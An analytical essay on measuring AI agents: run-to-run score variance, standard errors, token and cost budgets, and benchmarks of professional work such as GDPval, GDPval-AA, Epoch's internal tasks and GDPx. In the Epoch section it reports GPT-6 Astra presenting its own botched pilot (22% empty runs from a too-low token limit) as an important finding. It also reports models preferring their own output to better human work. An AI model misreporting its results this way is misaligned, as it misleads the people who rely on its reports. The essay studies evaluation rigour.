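An agent's score varies from run to run, even with perfect tasks and identical machines. A language model normally chooses each token at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely token and so give the same output each time, but small rounding differences on the servers can still change which token ranks highest. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists the environment and the grading as sources of variation.

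Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same test is repeated. They ran three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures, and put each of these 12 configurations through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation.

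A small difference early in a run can lead to a different result. In one example, an agent had to change the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of the same model at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the relevant class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

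An agent's score on a single long task can vary greatly between runs. *SaaS-Bench (2026)*, which tests agents on business software, reports that the same agent scored between 0 and 0.679 in different runs of one task, although the software started in an identical state each time.

Averaging over many tasks hides much of the variation between runs on individual tasks. *SWE-agent (2024)* reported six runs of one agent that all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, and judged this variation to be low. But the runs solved different sets of tasks, and together they solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, nearly twice as many as an average run.

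The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points compares the best of ten runs with the worst, so it exaggerates how far two ordinary runs differ. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which was typical, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points. That is still enough to make a reported improvement of 2 points from one run of each agent nearly worthless as evidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

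n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs of each agent, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ = 1.5, an improvement of 2 points takes 9 runs of the full benchmark and an improvement of 1 point takes 36, as Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate.

### Is 34.4% better than 33.8%?

The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol (34.4%) and Claude Fable 5 (33.8%) on Terminal-Bench 3.0 is worth less than half of one of its 74 tasks. If an agent attempts n tasks once each and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

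√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.34 × 0.66/74) ≈ 0.055,

or 5.5 points. For the gap between two agents with independent errors of this size, it is 5.5 × √2 ≈ 7.8 points. The observed gap is less than a tenth of that, so these scores provide practically no evidence about which of the two models is better at such work.

Repeating the runs helps, but less than one might expect, because two kinds of luck are involved. An agent may have good or bad runs, and the benchmark may happen to contain tasks that suit it. With k runs per task,

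(standard error)² = (V_tasks + V_runs/k)/n.

V_tasks measures how much the agent's chance of success varies between tasks, and V_runs measures how unpredictable its result is on a given task. More runs reduce only the part of the score's variance that comes from V_runs. The results of Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough estimate of that part. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on 500 tasks corresponds to about 3.9 points on 74 tasks, which would mean that V_tasks and V_runs each account for about half of the total variance. Five runs per task would then reduce the standard error from 5.5 points to 4.3, and unlimited runs would reduce it to 3.9.

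An evaluator who treated five runs of 74 tasks as 370 separate tasks would calculate a standard error of only 2.5 points. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* warns against this kind of mistake and finds that methods that ignore how the data are grouped give biased estimates.

If we only want to know which agent does better on these 74 tasks, chance in how the tasks were chosen no longer matters. Terminal-Bench plots 272 runs for Sol and 265 for Fable 5. By the same rough estimate, the standard error of the difference between their scores on these tasks is about 2.9 points, still nearly five times the difference itself.

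Comparing the agents task by task is often more useful than adding runs. Only tasks that one agent solves and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose agents A and B each attempt n tasks once, A solves b tasks that B fails, and B solves c tasks that A fails. A's lead is then (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. If b is 8 and c is 4 on 74 tasks, A leads by 5.4 points with a standard error of 4.7, compared with 7.8 if the scores are treated as independent. This method works only if evaluators publish results for each task. Even then, if the agents' results differed on the same share of tasks, a gap of 0.6 points would need about 18,000 tasks to reach two standard errors.

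Websites may also calculate margins of error differently. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the Terminal-Bench site lists a score of 79.3% with a margin of 1.5 points, while Harbor, the platform that hosts the benchmark, lists what appears to be the same entry with a margin of 2.9. The margins for three other scores also differ by a factor of about two, so one site probably gives a single standard error and the other a 95% interval. The top four scores on Harbor's September 2026 list are within 0.7 points of one another, with margins of 1.4 to 1.9.

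Overlapping intervals don't prove that two entries are tied. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* rightly cautions that the top ten entries are closer than their ranks suggest, because their 95% intervals overlap heavily. But the first entry, at 84.7 ± 2.1, and the seventh, at 80.2 ± 2.6, are about 2.6 standard errors apart, even though their intervals overlap slightly.

The two leaders of version 3.0 were further apart in the next version, and the small lead under the old limits was no guide to their order under the new ones. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Fable 5 scored 44.5% and Sol 37.3%, each with a margin of 3.8 points. If these are 95% intervals, the margin on the gap is about 5.4 points, so Fable 5's lead of 7.2 is probably more than run-to-run luck. The removal of eight tasks can't fully explain the change, because Fable 5's score was equivalent to 25.0 solved tasks out of 74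 on version 3.0 and 29.4 out of 66 on version 4.0, and removing tasks can't increase the number solved. The longer time limit, the extra resources, the repaired tasks and changes in the agents' settings are all possible causes.

### Budgets of tokens, turns and money

Besides time, an evaluator can cap tokens, turns or cost, and equalizing one of these usually leaves the others unequal. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Fable 5 wrote more tokens than Sol but took fewer steps, so a tight token limit would tend to hurt Fable 5 and a tight turn limit would tend to hurt Sol. Their scores were nearly equal, so the choice of limit could have decided which ranked first.

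Even without tight limits, similar scores can come at very different prices. These entries are from the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard as of October 2026.

| Model | Score | Tokens used | Cost of the full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.8% | 8.0 billion | $4,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.8% | 19.4 billion | $7,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $3,300 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $600 |
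| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.4% | 21.6 billion | $9,600 |

Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol got the same score and used about the same number of tokens, but Astra cost more than five times as much. For the same money, a buyer could run Sol several times on each task and keep the best result, if they could recognise it. Sonnet 5.5 costs more to run than Opus 5.5 because it uses more than twice as many tokens, although smaller models usually cost less per token.

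Each of these units can distort comparisons. Developers can change their prices at any time, and different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Faulty tasks also distort how many tokens and how much money a success appears to require. In an earlier version of *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re calculated that 28.8% of the tokens in failed runs on the tasks they later changed had gone into work that the repaired version confirms as solvable.

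A single limit is enough if the buyer will work under the same limit. For a more general comparison, an evaluator can report scores at several limits. Buchanan and colleagues did this for six pairings of model and harness, plotting the share of tasks solved at least once against the time and tokens allowed. GLM 5.1 solved many tasks under a low limit, while GPT-5.4 also reached a high level but needed more tokens. Testing at one low and one high limit would be enough to show whether the order of two models depends on the limit. Making only the long runs and counting the tasks each agent had finished by an earlier time would save money, but the count may differ from the score in a separate short run. Some benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench since version 3.0, tell the agent how long it has, and an agent that expects eight hours may plan its work differently from one that expects thirty minutes.

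## Do scores from a sandbox predict real work better?

Scores from a sandbox probably do predict real work better when one person could do that work alone at a computer, but nobody seems to have published a direct test of this. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks built from professional assignments. The top current model differs from one of these benchmarks to another.

### Two meanings of a fair test

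When people call a test with tools fairer, some mean that every model faces equal conditions, so any gap in scores comes from the models. Others mean that the test resembles the work its score is supposed to predict.

Making conditions more equal can make a test less realistic. To give every model the same tools in GDPval-AA, for example, an evaluator would have to remove the image viewer, because text-only models can't use it. A model that normally looks at its slides before submitting them would then have to submit them without checking them, and its score would be a worse guide to the slides a customer would get.

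Making a test more realistic can also make conditions less equal. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) presented *GDPval*, the OpenAI benchmark whose public tasks GDPval-AA reuses. They ran Claude through its ordinary user interface to include a new feature for creating files. They ran OpenAI's own models with web search and a code tool, and installed extra software for them. Customers would use the models in roughly these ways. Claude's documents and slides looked better than the other models', but the file feature may be part of the reason.

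### What tools add and what a sandbox leaves out

The case for allowing tools in benchmarks is that professionals and deployed models both use them, so a closed-book score can badly understate what a model can do at work, as it did with specialised charts. About two-thirds of GDPval tasks come with at least one file that the worker needs.

The argument against is that a generic sandbox still doesn't resemble a workplace closely. It has no colleagues to ask and none of the company's own systems, and its instructions are usually clearer than a real request. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work with incomplete instructions and conflicting records, a client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a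 tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it did not warn her that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through or was delayed. A benchmark that graded only the answer to Anna's question would have given the agent full credit.

Some newer tests include more of the workplace. Turing, an AI company, built its CompanyBench from five years of private records at one financial technology firm. The agent must deliver its work as an employee would, for example by posting a summary to the firm's chat system or filing a ticket. But even a perfect simulation of computer work would leave out much of most jobs. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is just one of many tasks in most jobs.

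The choice of tasks is another problem. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. If models improve faster on easily graded work than on other work, their scores will rise faster than their usefulness.

Most of these objections apply at least as strongly to closed-book tests, which also leave out colleagues and company systems and also favour questions whose answers can be marked. They are good reasons not to treat a sandbox score as a measure of job performance, but they don't favour the closed-book score. Training may be an exception, because if developers train models heavily on sandbox tasks and hardly at all on closed-book ones, the sandbox score could become more inflated than the closed-book score.

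### How OpenAI built GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were done on a computer, with more weight given to important and frequent tasks. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors.

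OpenAI then recruited professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 years on average, to write tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, any files it needs, and the professional's finished product. Other people reviewed each task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has published the requests and files for 220 of them. The median task in this public set takes an expert five hours, and the longest takes 100 hours.

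To grade a model, the team showed the model's work and the professional's to another expert in the same occupation, without labels, and asked which was better. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team had each model attempt every public task three times and had each attempt graded three times, which gave 1,980 comparisons per model.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. The models tested date from 2025, so the figure is far out of date as a measure of AI, but the method still matters because few benchmarks compare the two directly.

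The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Experts also disagreed in 29% of cases. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of ratings. They called it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including roughly 3% catastrophic. In most of the rest, they considered it usable but weaker than the professional's.

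### Shorter instructions and better checking

GDPval's requests are unusually complete. To test how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened them to 42% of their original length on average by leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

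A score on GDPval's full instructions therefore overstates what a manager would get from a brief request. But the experiment may exaggerate the problem, because GPT-5 had to finish the task without asking questions, while a new employee given the same brief request could ask the manager for details.

The team also tested how much GPT-5 would gain from checking its own work. GPT-5 often submitted files with obvious visual faults, including black squares in more than half of its PDFs. In a longer prompt, the team told it to convert every page or slide to an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and fix what it found. The share of runs in which GPT-5 inspected its files this way rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The rate at which experts preferred GPT-5's work rose by about 5 percentage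 points.

GPT-5 had the tools to make these checks but rarely used them until prompted to, so access to a tool isn't enough to make a test realistic. A company that uses a model every day would soon notice black squares in its output and change its instructions, but on a benchmark with a fixed prompt, the model would keep losing points for them.

### From a win rate to time saved

A win rate doesn't tell an employer how much time a model would save. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this for a worker who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

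M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is its win rate and H is the time the professional would need alone. On the public tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and has a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 produces a file 90 times as fast as the professional, but a worker who uses it finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without it. The model saves time only if its score, w, is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have made the worker slower. A rise in the score from 5% to 15% would therefore save this worker no time, while a rise from 30% to 40% would save about 40 minutes per task.

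The estimate also depends on how good the work has to be. The formula assumes that the worker redoes everything that loses to the professional's version. If the worker redid only the 29% of losses that experts rated bad or catastrophic, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, and the worker would finish 2.2 times as fast. A firm that needs the best possible work would gain far less from the same model than one that needs only usable work. Neither estimate accounts for the harm from a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

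GDPval covers only self-contained work on a computer. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or communication with other people. The win rate was highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily on longer ones, so the average over all tasks may overstate how well a model would do for someone who mostly has long projects.

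### What GDPval-AA changes

GDPval-AA reruns the 220 public GDPval tasks with every model in the same harness, Stirrup, using its web, code and image tools. Conditions are therefore much more equal than in OpenAI's original test, but the grading is further from real work.

Artificial Analysis compares two models' submissions with each other instead of with a professional's work. For each comparison, one of three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) receives the task, the files and both submissions without the models' names, and decides which submission is better. The firm first spreads comparisons evenly over tasks and opponents, then concentrates on models with similar ratings, where each comparison gives the most information.

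The results become an Elo rating, a scale best known from chess. On the usual version of this scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time. Only differences have a meaning, so someone has to fix one point on the scale.

Artificial Analysis has changed the fixed point of the GDPval-AA scale twice this year. In the first version, agents had 100 turns and Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The second version appeared on 15 June 2026. It raised the limit to 250 turns, replaced the single judge with a panel and set human performance at 1000, as Blockchain News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* reports. Artificial Analysis also installed more software in the sandbox. Version 2.1 instead fixes DeepSeek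 V4.1 Flash at 1600 and accounts for each judge's past reliability.

Ratings from different versions are therefore not comparable. In early June, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1932, which is higher than today's leader's rating but was on the first version's scale. The current scale also has no human reference point, so it can't show how close any model is to a professional.

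These are the eleven models among the fifteen highest entries in late November 2026, each at its best setting, as listed by Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Rating | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1809 | ±24 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1770 | ±23 |
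| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1767 | ±18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 1746 | ±21 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1733 | ±24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1730 | ±18 |

The first five models are too close to rank with confidence. Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.2 by 36 points, which would mean winning about 55% of their comparisons, but the margin of error on that lead is about 37 points. Changing a model's reasoning setting can affect the score more than switching to another model. Fable 5.2 drops by 77 points at its second-highest reasoning setting, more than the gap between Opus 5.5 and Qwen4 Max.

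Replacing human experts with AI judges makes it affordable to test many models, but it adds a source of error. Blockchain News reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, has criticised the second version for relying on AI judges and for leaving the meaning of its human rating unclear. In the original GDPval, OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, fairly close to the 71% agreement between two experts. Artificial Analysis uses different judges, so that figure doesn't apply to them.

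A judge may favour models from its own developer, but the rankings suggest that this is not the main influence. Meta and Kimi hold second and third place without a judge on the panel, while OpenAI has a judge but no model in the top fifteen entries. A bias shared by all three judges, such as a preference for polished files over correct ones, would be harder to detect.

The tasks are also public, so developers can prepare their models for them. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its main index in version 5.0 and now reports it separately. The index's largest test of office work is AA-Briefcase, the offline benchmark of long projects.

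### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI made its test more realistic still by giving models the work its own employees do. The idea goes back to *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his tasks to AI agents in February 2026, and the agents failed all of them.

In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It made one attempt at each task without human help. Epoch then scored the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work.

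Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but Hong and colleagues explain that a person who submitted any of this work would have had it rejected or sent back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the tested models. The experiment may have met many of the requirements on Epoch's list, but its main conclusion was wrong.

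Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason for caution about AI judges.

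The comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is the most useful result for this question. The October index scores come from Mantell and Stewart, and Fable 5.2's score comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Round | Model | Benchmark index | Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
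| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | roughly the same as Fable 5.2 | 65% |

In November, the two leading models had nearly the same index score but were 17 points apart on Epoch's work. The index still seems to predict large differences. In October, the open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with clearly defined tasks that the leading models handled better.

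How much of the gap is luck? Suppose the November round was about as large as the first, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of

25/√11 ≈ 7.5 points.

A 17-point gap would then be a little over two standard errors. Fable 5.2 is probably better at this work, but its true lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

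The test also can't show how dependable the models are, because each made only one attempt. Another Artificial Analysis benchmark, AA-AnalystAgent, counts a question as correct only if the agent answers it correctly five times out of five. An agent that is right 90% of the time on every question would score about 59% (0.9⁵). This scoring method is closer to what an employer needs if nobody will check the answers.

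No model met the standard on any task, but Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps dropping the tasks that models master, the remaining ones will always make models look far from ready.

Epoch is also a single employer, and its work is unusual. Few companies ask their staff to design AI experiments or estimate the size of data centres, and another employer might care less about the style of a chart. The result is good evidence about what Epoch should use, but much weaker evidence for an employer such as a law firm.

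### Other work gives another winner

Another test of professional work, GDPx, ranks the same two models in the opposite order. The research firm SemiAnalysis released it in November, with 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they call it bad at software engineering. They consider Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

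The tests need not contradict each other, because they sample different work. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They prefer fields where they expect the most advanced models to have the largest effect, so they leave out government and real estate. A single index can hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but 3 points behind on the software version of it.

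Even tests that use paid work can give very different impressions of the same generation of models. The first results from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems actual work assignments, came out in October 2025, when the best model was nearly level with professionals on GDPval. One of the index's researchers told The Washington Post (2026) that models were "not close" to automating real jobs. Both benchmarks tested AI agents with tools, so adding tools does not determine how well a benchmark represents work.

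### The study that is missing

None of these results shows whether scores with tools predict real work better than scores without them. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks, and its comparison with Epoch's tasks doesn't separate benchmarks that allow tools from those that don't. No published study appears to have correlated both the closed-book and the sandbox scores of the same models with their results on real jobs.

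A study of whether sandbox scores predict real work better than closed-book scores would need three results for each model: a closed-book score, a sandbox score and a measure of its performance on real jobs. The closed-book questions and sandbox tasks should come from the same field, or the comparison would partly reflect differences between subjects. The jobs should be work that an employer needed, and the model should have access to the employer's systems and to people who can answer its questions. The people who use the work could record, without knowing which model produced it, whether they accepted it, how many hours they spent correcting it and how many serious errors they found.

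The models should also be of similar age. Nearly all scores have risen over the past three years, so almost any benchmark would correlate strongly with job performance across models from 2023 to 2026. A buyer usually chooses between models released a few months apart, so the study should test whether C or S predicts which of those is better.

The main practical obstacle is the number of models the study would need. Suppose the true correlation with W is 0.8 for the sandbox score and 0.6 for the closed-book score, and the two scores correlate at 0.7 with each other. The study would then need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few employers would try 50 models on work that matters to them, and there may not be 50 sufficiently different models of similar age.

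A more practical design would use perhaps ten current models and many employers. Before the work begins, the researchers would record which model in each closely matched pair scores higher on each benchmark. They would then count how often the higher-scoring model did better at each employer. These separate counts would also show whether a benchmark that predicts well for an accounting firm also predicts well for a hospital, a difference that a single correlation across all employers would hide.
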